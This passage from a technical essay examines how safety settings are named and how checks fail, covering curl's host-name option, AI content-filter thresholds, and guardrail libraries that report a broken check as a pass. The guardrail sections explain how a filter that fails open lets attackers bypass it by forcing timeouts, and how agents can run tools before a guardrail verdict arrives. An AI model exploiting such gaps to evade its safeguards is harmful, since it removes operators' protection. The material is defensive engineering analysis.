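Stenberg (2012) objected that if new versions of curl treated 1 as safe, more developers would write `TRUE`, and their programs would run without the check on any machine that still had an older version. He therefore made 1 an error, which forced developers to write 2, a value that was safe everywhere. curl's *Changes in 7.28.1* (2012), dated 20 November, lists the change.

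The error could also keep other settings from taking effect, because PHP's function for setting a list of curl options stops at the first one that fails. A Gentoo Linux contributor, blueness (2012), reported in *CURL >= 7.28.1 no longer support value 1 for CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST* that web pages were arriving with their first characters missing. The test script requested the page's headers in an option listed after the host-name check, so PHP never set that option. The script then removed the start of the page as if it were the headers. PHP's developers fixed this by converting `true` to 2 and showing the programmer a notice.

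In 2019, curl (2019) made the values 1 and 2 equivalent, after nearly seven years of returning errors meant to make applications notice the problem. The version ranges below come from curl's manual.

| curl version | What it does with the value 1 | Does it check the host name? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7.28.0 | Accepts it as a debugging option | No, any name will do |
| 7.28.1 to 7.65.3 | Returns an error and keeps the previous value | Yes, unless the program had earlier set the option to 0 |
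| 7.66.0 and later | Treats it as 2 | Yes |

The redesign fixed existing programs. Once a server's administrator updated curl, Amazon's faulty line of code was harmless, even if nobody at the shop knew it was there.

In his 2025 post on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg still blames developers' habits, not the interface, for the many programs that skip certificate checks. He is probably right about the hundreds of thousands of matches he found on GitHub, since those developers wrote `FALSE` or 0 and turned the check off as they intended. Georgiev and colleagues are right about Amazon and PayPal, whose programmers tried to turn the check on and didn't get it. But their advice never to rely on a library's defaults and always to set the secure options explicitly fits their own evidence badly, because Amazon's programmers were trying to do that.

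### Names chosen to alarm

Some designers put a warning in the name of a dangerous feature. The cryptography.io library has a "hazmat" layer, and the word appears in the import lines of programs that use it. React, a toolkit for building web pages, displays text as plain text by default, so code that an attacker types into a comment doesn't run. A developer who wants to insert raw HTML must use an attribute called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has an option called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which lets the model act without asking the user to approve each step.

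There appear to be no experiments on whether such names change what developers do, which is typical of the field. *Don't forget your classics* collected 883 recommendations on designing software and interfaces from 65 papers and found that researchers had tested fewer than a quarter of them. Only three of the 13 papers specifically about security APIs had tested recommendations.

The closest evidence comes from the programming language Rust, where programmers must use the keyword `unsafe` to mark operations that the compiler can't check for memory errors. Evans, Campbell and Soffa (2020), in *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?*, found the keyword in fewer than 30% of Rust libraries. *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024), based on 19 interviews and 160 survey responses, found that participants tried to keep such code short, contained and well documented.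 The word itself may do little to explain these findings, since the compiler rejects these operations outside code marked `unsafe` and many programs never need them.

Developers see an alarming name only in code that they open. More than half of the libraries in the 2020 Rust study depended on unsafe code somewhere in the libraries they called, and participants in the 2024 Rust study rarely audited the libraries they used. If a chatbot framework turns off a filter internally, the people who build on it won't see the setting, whatever its name is.

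A milder name can leave developers confused. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) identified about 45,000 repositories of AI models that run their own code when someone loads the model. In developers' discussions, it found widespread misconceptions about the "trust" flags that permit this. A developer may read "trust" as a judgment about the publisher's reputation, when the flag actually lets the publisher's code run on the developer's machine. The study didn't compare the flags with any other wording, so the name is only a plausible cause of the confusion.

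An alarming name may not deter developers even when they understand the risk. The programmer Simon Willison gave a talk in which he explained why nobody should ever use `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and also showed three projects he had built with it. He preferred to call the option "YOLO mode". He is only one enthusiast, but he clearly understood the risk and accepted it for the results.

Alarming names are still worth using because they take almost no effort to add. Unlike a warning in the manual, they stay in the code when somebody copies it, and a reviewer can search a whole project for "dangerously" in seconds. They help least where the developer has no safer option, as with key storage in cryptography.io.

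### What "high" means in a content filter

The model APIs have mostly avoided curl's mistake about types. A developer sets a Gemini filter with a text value such as `block_only_high`, so `true` can't be converted to a number as it is in curl. But it can be hard to tell what "high" refers to.

In the Gemini API, the "high" in `block_only_high` refers to the probability that content is unsafe, not its severity. Google illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, though a reader might find the second more severe. Google gives no ratings, but suppose that the first rates high for probability and low for severity, and the second rates medium for probability and high for severity. If a developer writing a children's game picks `block_only_high` to stop only the gory sentence, the filter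 blocks the first sentence and allows the second.

No other threshold helps. The filter blocks a text $x$ when its probability rating $p(x)$ reaches the threshold $t$:

$$\text{block } x \text{ if } p(x) \ge t$$

Since the punch has the higher rating, every threshold low enough to block the slashing also blocks the punch.

Google's cloud platform rates both probability and severity, and its API offers two blocking methods. PROBABILITY uses only the first rating. SEVERITY, the default, uses both, and according to Google it blocks a response if either rating reaches the threshold. A developer who chose SEVERITY in order to ignore probability would get a filter that still blocks on probability. The platform's web console can use only probability, so a developer could tune the filter there, copy the equivalent threshold into a program and get a stricter filter.

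On Azure, by contrast, low, medium and high are grades of severity. The table applies the invented ratings to each service.

| Setting | "The robot punched me" | "The robot slashed me up" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API, `block_only_high` | Blocked | Allowed |
| Gemini API, `block_medium_and_above` | Blocked | Blocked |
| Google Cloud API, `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH`, default method | Blocked | Blocked |
| Google Cloud console, "Block few" | Blocked | Allowed |
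| Azure, blocking high severity only | Allowed | Blocked |

Only Azure's scale does what the game's developer wanted, but it doesn't let developers limit the filter to high-confidence detections. In Amazon's guardrails, "high" is the strongest filter setting, so a developer who assumes it means the same in Azure could end up with the loosest one.

These are predictions from the documentation. Nobody has measured how many developers misread the thresholds, and some will find out by testing.

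### OFF and BLOCK_NONE

On Google's cloud platform, neither `OFF` nor `BLOCK_NONE` blocks anything through the adjustable filters, but only `BLOCK_NONE` keeps the safety ratings. Most people would take the two names to mean the same thing.

A developer might want to watch a new chatbot for a month before choosing a threshold, using a program that counts the answers Google rates medium or high. The count is meaningful with `BLOCK_NONE`, but with `OFF` the program finds no ratings, and unless its author planned for that, the monthly report will show zero harmful answers. The chatbot behaves identically under both settings. Since `BLOCK_NONE` isn't open to every customer, some developers who want ratings will probably have to choose `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH` and accept some blocking.

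The same list includes `HARM_BLOCK_THRESHOLD_UNSPECIFIED`, which Google describes as blocking at the default threshold. The default for recent models is `OFF`, so a filter set to this value blocks nothing on those models.

The confusion arises because one setting controls both whether to rate content and whether to block it. Two settings would be clearer. If there is only one setting, "rate only" would describe `BLOCK_NONE` better than its current name does.

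### Rules for naming settings

Curl's history supports some rules fairly well, while others are only sensible guesses.

| Rule | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Use named values for a setting with more than two states | Evidence: the faulty Amazon and PayPal code |
| Give neighbouring settings the same type | Evidence: the same cases, though nobody has tested this separately |
| Never let an unrecognised value weaken protection | Evidence: curl's redesign made the faulty line safe |
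| Name an option after what happens when someone uses it | Judgment |
| Put the measured quantity in a threshold's name, as in `block_high_severity` | Judgment, from the filters' documentation |
| Use separate settings for rating and blocking | Judgment |
| Give options that remove protection an alarming name | Judgment, with weak support from Rust |

The evidence here is documented mistakes in real products, which is weaker than evidence from an experiment. Developers can also give a numeric setting a value that nobody defined. In the code that GNUnet (2019) copied into its own version of curl, the values 1, 2 and 3 turn on the host-name check for proxy servers and 4 turns it off.

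Georgiev and colleagues proposed describing settings by their consequences. They suggested that a library could replace the option to verify the host name with the question "Anyone can impersonate the server. Ok or not?" A model API could replace `OFF` with something like `no_blocking_no_ratings`. The rule would also exclude calling a mode "Fail-Safe" when it lets requests through.

A small experiment could test whether clearer names help. Researchers could show one group of developers a filter's settings under their current names and another group the same settings under clearer names, then ask which of ten sentences each setting would block. If 40% of developers misjudged the settings under the current names and 20% did under the clearer ones, about 80 people in each group would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

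Providers could correct a misleading setting faster than Stenberg could. He banned the value 1 before redefining it because old copies of curl would stay on people's machines for years. A content filter runs on the provider's servers, so a new meaning reaches every program on the day the provider introduces it. The provider can easily make a safe correction, such as treating an ambiguous value as the stricter of its two meanings. But it can also weaken a setting in programs whose developers haven't touched the code, so a change in that direction should come with a new name and an error for the old one.

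## What should happen when a check fails, breaks or finishes too late?

A program should treat a check that didn't finish as a third outcome, separate from a pass or a block, and should not take any irreversible action based on it. For an ordinary chat answer, the choice between allowing and blocking is less clear, because wrongly allowing the answer sometimes does less harm than wrongly blocking it. Guardrail libraries often report a broken check as a pass, and a similar error in cryptographic libraries caused serious vulnerabilities.

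A developer who has turned a filter on and chosen a sensible threshold still has to deal with four different events:

- Block: the check finds a violation and stops the content before anyone sees it.
- Broken check: the check crashes or times out, so there is no verdict.
- Late verdict: the check finds a violation after the user has read the answer or a tool has acted.
- Cut-off: the check stops an answer midway, and the user is left with part of it.

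Most developers probably test a filter by typing in something offensive, which produces only the first event.

### An error that counted as success

To check a digital signature, a program that uses the OpenSSL library can call a function named `EVP_VerifyFinal`. It returns 1 for a good signature, 0 for a bad one and -1 if something went wrong during the check. OpenSSL's own code for connecting to a server used to test the result like this:

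```c
if (!EVP_VerifyFinal(&md_ctx, p, (int)n, pkey))
    /* bad signature: reject the server */
```

In C, the exclamation mark means "not" and every number except 0 counts as true, so the code rejected a signature only when the function returned 0.

| Result | Meaning | Old test | Corrected test (`<= 0`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good signature | Accept | Accept |
| 0 | Bad signature | Reject | Reject |
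| -1 | The check broke | Accept | Reject |

An attacker could cause the -1 on purpose. According to OpenSSL's *Incorrect checks for malformed signatures* (2009), someone running a malicious server, or sitting between a client and a real server, could send a malformed signature and get past validation. The flaw, CVE-2008-5077, affected connections to servers with DSA or ECDSA keys, but not the more common RSA keys. Ordinary tests would have missed it, because the check returns 1 for a genuine signature and 0 for a well-formed forgery, and the code handled both correctly.

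The function's own developers had misread its result, and the patch corrected tests of this kind in ten source files. oCERT, which coordinated fixes for open-source software, listed nine other packages with the same or a very similar mistake. They included NTP, which sets computers' clocks over a network, BIND, which translates domain names into addresses, and software for Belgian identity cards.

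The documentation had given all three return values correctly, and OpenSSL's *EVP_VERIFYINIT* (2026) still does, because the function still works the same way. OpenSSL can't easily change it, since existing programs may depend on the negative value to tell a broken check from a forged signature.

### A failure reported in a second place

Other libraries reported failures in places that callers didn't check. Georgiev and colleagues described a certificate validation function in GnuTLS, another encryption library, that gives both a return value and a separate status. The return value is negative if there is no certificate. If the certificate is self-signed, meaning that it is signed with the server's own key and not by an outside authority, the return value is 0 and only the status shows the problem.

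The text-based browser Lynx checked the status only when the return value was negative. Its code contained two identical tests for an unknown certificate issuer, but neither ran when the issuer was unknown. Lynx therefore accepted certificates that anyone could have made.

OpenSSL's function for opening a connection has a similar trap. For some certificate errors it returns OK and records the failure internally, so the program has to call a second function to find out. Java's host-name check, when it runs, throws an exception, which is an error that stops the program unless the programmer has written code to catch it. A programmer can forget to read a status without noticing, but an exception is harder to overlook, though a careless programmer can still catch it and carry on.

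### Mail programs that showed the text anyway

*Efail* (Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues, 2018) described attacks on encrypted email. An attacker who had obtained an encrypted message altered it without being able to read it, then sent it to the victim. The victim's mail program decrypted it and sent the decrypted text to the attacker.

The alteration relies on a property of CBC, the mode in which each block depends on the previous encrypted block. With $D_K$ for decryption of a single block, the program recovers the text as

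$$P_i = D_K(C_i) \oplus C_{i-1}$$

An attacker who knows $P_i$ can turn it into any chosen text $Q$ by replacing $C_{i-1}$ with

$$C'_{i-1} = C_{i-1} \oplus P_i \oplus Q$$

because the two copies of $P_i$ then cancel out. Messages in S/MIME, an email encryption standard that companies typically use, usually begin with the same words, so the attacker knows one block. By reusing it, the attacker can write an HTML image tag around the secret text. The mail program then requests an image from an address that contains the message.

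An integrity check, which detects any change to the encrypted text, would prevent this. S/MIME had none in common use. OpenPGP, the rival standard, had a modification detection code (MDC), but several mail programs showed the altered text with a warning when the check failed. According to the researchers' website, EFAIL, 25 of 35 S/MIME programs and 10 of 28 OpenPGP programs could leak text. Some of the ten OpenPGP programs may have leaked it through other faults, so the number that ignored a failed check is uncertain.

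The developers of GnuPG, the best-known OpenPGP program, rejected the blame. Their official statement, *Efail press release* (Hansen, 2018), called Efail an attack on "broken email clients that ignore GnuPG's warnings". GnuPG had supported the code since 2000, and a mail program that respected its errors was safe.

That is true, but the sample output in the same statement weakens the defence. GnuPG prints the decrypted message first, then a warning that nothing protected its integrity, then `DECRYPTION_FAILED`. A mail program that displays text as it arrives has already shown the message, and perhaps fetched the image, before GnuPG reports the failure.

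One developer's experience supports a different design, in which a library handles errors for the developer. Andre Heinecke wrote the decryption code for GnuPG's Outlook add-in. Reiter (2018), in *efail -> improvements*, quotes his admission that he "didn't really know about the importance of MDC" at the time. He believed his code was safe anyway because it used a wrapper library that handled GnuPG's errors. Older versions of the add-in didn't use the wrapper, and he thought that in those versions the error wasn't passed from one program to the other.

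GnuPG warned about messages that lacked the code instead of rejecting them because some other OpenPGP programs had adopted it late, as a post in the GnuPG mailing list's *Efail or OpenPGP is safer than S/MIME* explains. GnuPG turned the warning into an error for modern ciphers in October 2015, according to a release note on the same list. It kept the warning for two older ciphers because people had legitimate mail archives and backups from the previous century, as a developer explained in the Cryptography mailing list's *Vulnerability found in badly broken email apps that use PGP and S/MIME*. A strict rule would have locked them out of their own files.

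### What a program receives when a model API blocks something

In the interface Google documented in October 2026, a request fails with HTTP 400 (bad request) if the prompt or answer is blocked, and the program receives an error code instead of text. Google's older interface returned a blocked answer as a successful response with no text and a finish reason of `SAFETY`, so a program that ignored the finish reason showed an empty reply.

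The new form is harder to overlook, but its `safety` code covers both blocked prompts and blocked answers. The advice in Google's sample message is to modify the input and retry, which wrongly implies that the user was at fault if the model gave an offensive answer to an innocent question. The codes `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` and `blocklist` apply only to prompts. A program also has to distinguish all four codes from an ordinary malformed request, which can produce HTTP 400 too.

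Azure marks a blocked answer with a finish reason, while Anthropic uses the stop reason "refusal", so a developer who moves a program between the three providers has to rewrite the code that detects blocked answers. If the old code looks for a finish reason that the new provider never sends, it will treat blocked answers as normal.

Ignoring a block is usually less dangerous than ignoring a failed signature check, since the provider has withheld the text and the user sees a blank reply or an error. Ignoring a cut-off is riskier because the partial answer can look complete. For example, a classifier might stop a health assistant's answer after the dose of a painkiller but before the sentence about which patients must not take it. A program that passes answers to another program can also do damage, for example by importing the first half of a list as if it were the whole. With background requests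 to Gemini, a block appears as a `failed` status and an entry in a list of errors. In a stream, it arrives as an error event, possibly after the program has shown some words.

OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library advises developers to add a user's message to the stored conversation only after it passes the checks. Otherwise the program sends the blocked message back to the model on every later turn. According to OpenAI, the library raises an exception by default when a check finds a violation. When the violation is in a tool call, the library's ready-made agent instead rejects the call and can continue and explain the problem to the user, unless the developer chooses to halt the run.

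### When the check can't run

If a check in OpenAI's Guardrails library can't run, the library by default sets `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value it sets for harmless content, and continues. The 2025 and February 2026 editions of OpenAI's *Quickstart* both call this default "Fail-Safe Mode". The TypeScript version has the same default, according to OpenAI.

Calling the default "fail-safe" is misleading. Engineers usually call a device fail-safe if it moves to a harmless state when it breaks, as a train's air brakes do by clamping on when the pressure drops. OpenAI calls its strict option, which raises an exception when a check can't run, "Fail-Secure Mode". A developer who sees both terms could easily conclude that the default is the cautious one.

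OpenAI's example of a check that can't run is one with an invalid model name. If a developer mistypes the name of the model that does the checking, the program answers normally but checks nothing until someone fixes the typo. This is worse than a brief outage, and testing with ordinary questions won't reveal it.

A similar library from the security company Mend has the same default but adds a flag. According to Mend's *Error handling*, a broken check returns `enforcement_triggered=False` together with `execution_failed=True`. The flag is better than no signal, but it has the same weakness as GnuTLS, because a program that reads only `enforcement_triggered` will not detect the failure.

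Arcjet's rival product sensibly treats two cases differently. When a developer calls its check directly on a user's text, the check fails open, and Arcjet warns that an ALLOW "isn't proof that the rules ran". The program can call `hasFailedOpen()` to find out whether the check failed open. When Arcjet's software wraps a tool, it denies the call by default if the check can't run.

| Check | Default when it can't run | How a developer can make it stricter |
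|---|---|---|
| Azure content filter | Answer arrives unfiltered, with an error object in the response | Read the object and withhold the answer |
| OpenAI Guardrails library | Reports no violation | Set `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |
| Mend library | Reports no violation and sets a separate flag | Read the flag |
| Arcjet, direct check | Allows the text | Call `hasFailedOpen()` |
| Arcjet, wrapped tool | Denies the tool call | Already strict |

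Developers who write their own guardrails can make the same mistake in one line. In OpenAI's guide to its Agents SDK, the sample guardrail asks a second model whether a message is maths homework and blocks the message if this expression is true:

```javascript
result.finalOutput?.isMathHomework === true
```

If the second model gives no final answer, the expression is false and the message goes through. Another example, in the toolkit's March 2026 JavaScript documentation, explicitly replaces a missing verdict with `false`. Changing the test to `!== false` would block the message unless the second model had cleared it.

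The sample guardrail on the March 2026 page also had a reversed test, so it blocked everything except maths homework. A developer who copied it would notice that mistake at the first ordinary question, but might not notice for years how it handled missing verdicts.

### Tools that act before the verdict

By default, the OpenAI Agents SDK starts an input guardrail and the agent at the same time. This saves time on harmless messages, but OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools by the time the guardrail triggers.

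Suppose a guardrail takes 800 milliseconds to check a message while the agent runs in parallel. The agent takes 500 milliseconds to choose a tool and another 50 to delete a file. The file is therefore deleted 250 milliseconds before the program receives the exception reporting that the guardrail tripped. A developer who assumes the exception means the agent was stopped in time will wrongly tell the user that nothing happened.

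Users noticed early that an agent could act before its input guardrail had finished. In March 2025 rach (2025), in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*, gave the example of an agent that has access to a file system and a guardrail against deleting files. An OpenAI maintainer answered that the behaviour was intended and documented, and that developers who wanted the check to finish first could run it in their own code before starting the agent. In *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, another user, adeelmc, reported the same thing as a bug in version 0.1.0. OpenAI's activity logs showed tools running after the exception.

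The toolkit later added a `run_in_parallel` option, which developers can set to false to make the agent wait. RVV-karma wrote documentation describing the waiting mode as a way to save cost and prevent such races, and planned to publish the text after the option's release in version 0.5. The JavaScript equivalent, `runInParallel`, still defaulted to true in March 2026. The November 2026 guide sets it to false in its main example and recommends waiting when starting the agent would be too costly or risky.

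The option makes the developer choose between an 800-millisecond delay on every message and no protection for the first tool call. A toolkit could avoid most of this delay by starting the guardrail and the agent together but holding back the first tool call until the verdict arrives. In the example above, the agent would wait 300 milliseconds instead of 800, and the file would not be lost. An answer that uses no tools could begin just as early if the developer was willing to show text before the verdict.

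Streamed text raises the same problem. OpenAI's sample programs for its Guardrails library include ones labelled "Streaming (fast)", which show the answer while the checks run, and "Blocking (slow)", which validate the full answer first. Azure offers a similar choice. Its ordinary streaming mode holds back each piece of text until the classifiers have passed it. Its asynchronous mode sends text immediately and checks it alongside, so the user may read the offending words before a violation stops the stream.

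If a check flags a response after the user has received it, a website can remove the text from the screen, but a voice assistant can't take back a spoken sentence. The late check still has some use in a voice assistant, since the program can end the conversation and tell a human moderator.

### Code that handles all four events

A program that ignores all four events can be two lines long:

```python
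answer = ask_model(prompt)
display(answer.text)
```

The program works in every demonstration, but if the filter blocks the prompt, it crashes or shows a blank reply, depending on the provider. If the filter is down, the program displays unchecked text. If the verdict arrives late, the offending text stays on the screen. A cut-off answer looks to the user like a finished one.

The next version handles all four events. It assumes the developer has written a version of `ask_model` that streams the answer and translates the provider's signals into a `verdict` ("passed", "blocked" or missing) and an `ending` ("complete" or something else).

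```python
shown, verdict, ending = False, None, "cut off"
try:
    stream = ask_model(prompt)
    for piece in stream:
        display(piece)
        shown = True
    verdict, ending = stream.verdict, stream.ending
except ContentBlocked:
    verdict = "blocked"
```

if verdict == "blocked" and not shown:               # block
    display("This service can't answer that.")
elif verdict == "blocked" and ending == "complete":  # late verdict
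    replace_text("We have withdrawn this answer.")
elif ending != "complete":                           # cut-off
    replace_text("The answer was interrupted.")
elif verdict != "passed":                            # broken check
    replace_text("Please try again in a moment.")
    alert_developer()
```

The last test checks for a pass rather than a failure, so a missing verdict, an error object or a value that the provider adds later leads to the cautious branch. The corrected OpenSSL code also accepts only a positive result.

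This program fails closed. To make it fail open, the developer would delete the `replace_text` line in the last branch and keep the alert. The code covers only text. The check on a tool call has to finish before the tool runs, because an action such as a refund is harder to undo than text is to replace.

### Fail open or fail closed?

Suppose an application handles a million requests a day and its filter is down for 0.1% of them. Each day it will answer 1,000 requests unchecked if it fails open, or refuse them if it fails closed.

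Which is worse depends on what those requests contain. Let $h$ be the share of answers that would be harmful, $H$ the cost of showing one harmful answer and $R$ the cost of refusing one harmless request. Failing closed is better when

$$hH > (1-h)R, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{H}{R} > \frac{1-h}{h}$$

The table applies this to the two invented rates used earlier to discuss Google's defaults.

| Harmful answers | Fail open: harmful answers shown per day | Fail closed: harmless requests refused per day | Fail closed if one harmful answer is worse than |
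|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | About 1,000 | 9,999 refusals |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 990 | 99 refusals |

For a recipe assistant with the lower rate, failing open is clearly better. Every ten days it lets through one bad answer, probably a mild one, while failing closed would annoy about 10,000 people. If the filter catches 80% of harmful answers when it works, it already misses about 20 a day, so the outage adds almost nothing to the total. For a companion app that teenagers use, with the higher rate, failing closed is better, because a sexual message to a child is much worse than asking 99 people to try again.

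If each check fails independently with a probability of 0.1%, retrying once leaves only about one request a day without a verdict, and refusing that request does almost no harm. Retries help less when failures happen at the same time. An outage that lasts 0.1% of a day is about a minute and a half long, so a retry after two seconds will fail too, but a user who comes back five minutes later will get an answer.

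Refusal can also be harmful. A person who tells a support service that they want to die shouldn't receive an error message because a classifier timed out. The developer can prepare a fixed reply, which needs no filtering, with a crisis line's number and a way to reach a human.

The arithmetic assumes that the unchecked requests resemble the rest, and attackers can make that assumption false. CVE-2008-5077 was dangerous because the attacker chose when the check would break. If an unusually long or oddly encoded prompt makes a filter time out, and the application fails open, anyone who discovers this can bypass the filter every time. Developers can test for this by sending extreme inputs and counting the responses that carry an error note instead of a verdict. If certain inputs reliably cause errors, the application should refuse them even if it fails open during ordinary outages.

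Signature checks fail closed for the same reason. An honest server almost never sends a malformed signature, so $h$ is close to 1 and rejecting one does almost no harm. Old GnuPG archives were an exception, because most of the messages without an integrity code were genuine.

Tools that spend money, delete data or run commands should fail closed whatever the value of $h$, because one error can do serious damage that nobody can undo. This is consistent with Arcjet's defaults and OpenAI's advice on cybersecurity agents. If refusing everything would stop the service, the agent can keep answering questions without its tools until the check recovers.

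Configuration mistakes need their own rule. A misspelled model name leaves all million requests a day unchecked, instead of 1,000. If the application fails closed, developers find the mistake within a minute because nothing works. An application that fails open keeps working, so it should test its filter at startup by sending a prompt that the filter is certain to block, and refuse to start if the prompt gets through. It should also count unchecked requests while it runs, so that developers can notice if the filter breaks later.

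## Do documentation, code examples and warnings change what developers write?

Code examples strongly affect what developers write because developers tend to copy the first one that works. Written warnings seem to have little effect unless they appear when the developer makes the mistake and include a fix.

### Books, official pages or Stack Overflow

*How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 54 people with Android experience, mostly students, had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four programming tasks. One group could use only the official Android documentation, another only Stack Overflow, and a third only two books, while the fourth could use anything. The researchers made sure that each source contained a secure solution to every task, and their instructions didn't mention security.

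In one task, participants had to switch an app to an encrypted connection, but the server's certificate carried the wrong host name. A secure solution made an exception for that one certificate, while an insecure one accepted any certificate. The other tasks were to store a user's login and password, let the same developer's other apps use a service, and make a button dial customer support.

| Source of help | Working solutions | Secure ones among them |
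|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow only | 35 | 18 (51%) |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (66%) |
| Two books only | 37 | 27 (73%) |
| Official documentation only | 21 | 18 (86%) |

The group using the official documentation and the group using Stack Overflow each produced 18 solutions that were secure and worked, about a third of the tasks they attempted. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 insecure solutions that worked, while the documentation group produced only three. A much larger share of the documentation group's working solutions was therefore secure, and the difference is statistically significant, but the documentation didn't lead to more secure code. People who couldn't find a secure solution there mostly ended up with no working code.

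Participants who had only the official documentation or the books could often explain the secure solution without being able to write it. One said they "have to match signature, but don't know syntax". In a real job, these participants would look somewhere else, as the free-choice group did during the experiment. Its members read the official pages for a while, then often pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow as time ran out, and their results resembled the Stack Overflow group's.

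The books did best, with secure working code for about half the tasks, but only one person in the free-choice group opened one.

Participants visited 139 Stack Overflow threads. Of these, 41 were relevant to their tasks, and 20 of the 41 contained working code. Ten of those 20 threads had only insecure code, and in seven of the ten nobody discussed the security implications. Some participants recognised the danger, including one who said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the snippet.

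With 13 or 14 people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain. The 14 professionals wrote slightly more working code than the students, but about the same share of it was secure. The original paper, *You Get Where You're Looking for* (2016), also reports that 93.6% of 200,000 randomly chosen Android apps used at least one of the functions participants had used. That suggests the tasks were ordinary, but it doesn't show where the apps' developers found their code.

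### How much copied code ends up in apps?

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) looked for Stack Overflow code in finished apps. They extracted 3,834 different security-related snippets from Android questions and answers. Reviewers labelled 1,360 of them by hand, and the researchers trained a classifier on those labels. It rated 1,161 of the 3,834 snippets (30%) insecure. The researchers then searched 1,305,820 free Android apps for code with nearly the same structure and the same constants and function names.

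Matching snippets appeared in 200,672 apps (15.4% of those studied), and 196,403 of these apps contained at least one insecure snippet. But a single insecure snippet appeared in 180,388 apps. It replaces the certificate check with empty functions, so the app accepts any certificate. The other insecure snippets appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of those studied.

The researchers' tool recognised this snippet by its function names, because empty functions have no structure to compare. Java prescribes those names, so the count shows how many apps contained an empty certificate check but not where the check came from. Some probably arrived inside libraries, as Bugly's faulty check did. Fischer and colleagues concede that their method doesn't prove copying, since a snippet could have reached both Stack Overflow and the apps from a third source. They think copying is very likely, partly because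 the snippets found in the most apps also had more views. But a common mistake would attract many views and appear in many apps even if nobody copied it from the site.

The results for symmetric encryption are more informative because the tool had real code to compare. An insecure snippet appeared in 21,239 apps and a secure one in 19,452. If these matches come from copying, then copying spread secure code almost as widely as insecure code.

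Developers copied insecure snippets with a security warning in the comments more often than those without one. The warnings probably don't encourage copying. Popular snippets would attract both warnings and copies, and insecure answers with a warning averaged about 16,500 views, compared with 10,000 for those without. Still, 180,388 apps contained the empty certificate check, which had warnings beneath it.

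Developers can easily copy example code without the warning next to it. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, tells documentation writers that a developer may reach a random page through a web search, copy the example and miss the guidance around it.

### What developers ask for

Developers often search for help because they can't work out how to call an interface. For *Jumping Through Hoops* (2016), Nadi, Krüger and colleagues read the 100 most-viewed Stack Overflow questions about cryptography in Java, of which 93 were relevant. In 53 of those, the person knew roughly what they needed but not which functions to call, in what order or with what values. Only 14 were due to a lack of knowledge about cryptography, such as asking how to decrypt a hash. The two researchers who sorted the questions agreed only moderately on the categories, so these numbers are rough.

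They also surveyed 48 developers in two rounds. In the larger round, 24 of 37 found their usual cryptographic library hard to use, including nine who called themselves very knowledgeable about cryptography. Many asked for functions and examples built around a task, such as encrypting a file. Such functions would hide choices like the cipher mode, and one participant complained that ECB was a misleading default.

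Of the 2,317 relevant questions that Patnaik and colleagues sorted, 556 (24%) came from developers who couldn't find documentation, found it unclear or wanted example code. In another 195 (8%), the library's documentation already contained the answer, or the developers answered a simple question themselves. Better documentation might therefore prevent up to a quarter of the questions, but some developers won't read it however good it is. Most of the questions concerned OpenSSL, so the shares may describe that library better than the others.

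Only 25 of the questions (1%) came from developers who had used a function incorrectly. Documentation writers who rely on developers' questions to decide what to explain, as Acar and colleagues recommend, will rarely learn about misuse.

### Advice at the moment of the mistake

A library can print security advice when a program calls it in an unsafe way. For *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues changed PyCrypto to print a message in the developer's console whenever a program used a weak cipher, a weak hash function or ECB mode. The message identified the problem, the file and the line, and explained the risk. It also included a secure line of code to use instead, a way to turn the warning off, and links to further reading.

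The researchers recruited 53 Python developers, mostly through GitHub, and asked them to encrypt some text and to create and store a key. Some used the ordinary library and others the changed one. The message appeared for 11 insecure solutions, and the developers made eight of them secure. With the ordinary library, developers wrote 22 solutions that would have triggered the message and made only one of them secure.

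That difference is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the effect is less certain. With 11 cases, the true share of developers who respond could be from about 40% to 95%. Another five people quit the study after seeing a message, and counting them as failures would lower the success rate to about half.

The warning had no significant effect on how usable developers found the library. It also didn't stop their code from working, probably because it appeared only after the code had run. Only one participant turned it off. The warning also made people better judges of their own code's security. On the encryption task, all seven people who saw it rated their solution's security correctly, compared with 66% of those who used the ordinary library but would have seen the warning if it had been included.

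The message appeared for only half of the 22 insecure solutions written with the changed library. It didn't cover constant IVs, for example, or using a public-key cipher for the wrong job. A library can warn only about mistakes that its designers thought of and that it can detect. Across both groups, 27% of solutions were secure with the ordinary library and 51% with the changed one.

Of the eight developers who fixed their code, five chose a different cipher mode from the one suggested, and two of those five seem to have had trouble getting the suggested code to run.

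For *Listen to Developers!* (2020), Gorski, Acar and colleagues held four focus groups with 25 professional developers around Cologne, all of them men. The developers wrote down what a console warning should contain, sketched one, and then criticised the 2018 design. They wanted a shorter message with a label for its type, a title, the location in the code, a link to details elsewhere, and colour.

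The focus groups' list doesn't include replacement code, but it reflects opinions, and the groups didn't test whether a short message works as well. I would keep one line of working code in the message, because the message that worked had it and studies of documentation show how much developers rely on examples. The explanation can go behind the link.

### Help inside the editor

Help can also come earlier, while the developer is typing. Gorski and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers wrote significantly more secure code when using FixDroid, a plugin for Android's programming editor that highlights insecure code and offers quick fixes. The experiment had 39 participants, according to Nguyen, who worked on the tool for his doctorate.

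CogniCrypt, a plugin for the Eclipse editor, asks developers a few questions, such as what kind of data to encrypt, and generates cryptographic code from their answers. It then checks their code for misuse each time they save a file. In *Securing Your Crypto-API Usage Through Tool Support*, Krüger, Reif and colleagues had graduate students encrypt a file and send a message over an encrypted connection, using CogniCrypt for one task and plain Eclipse for the other.

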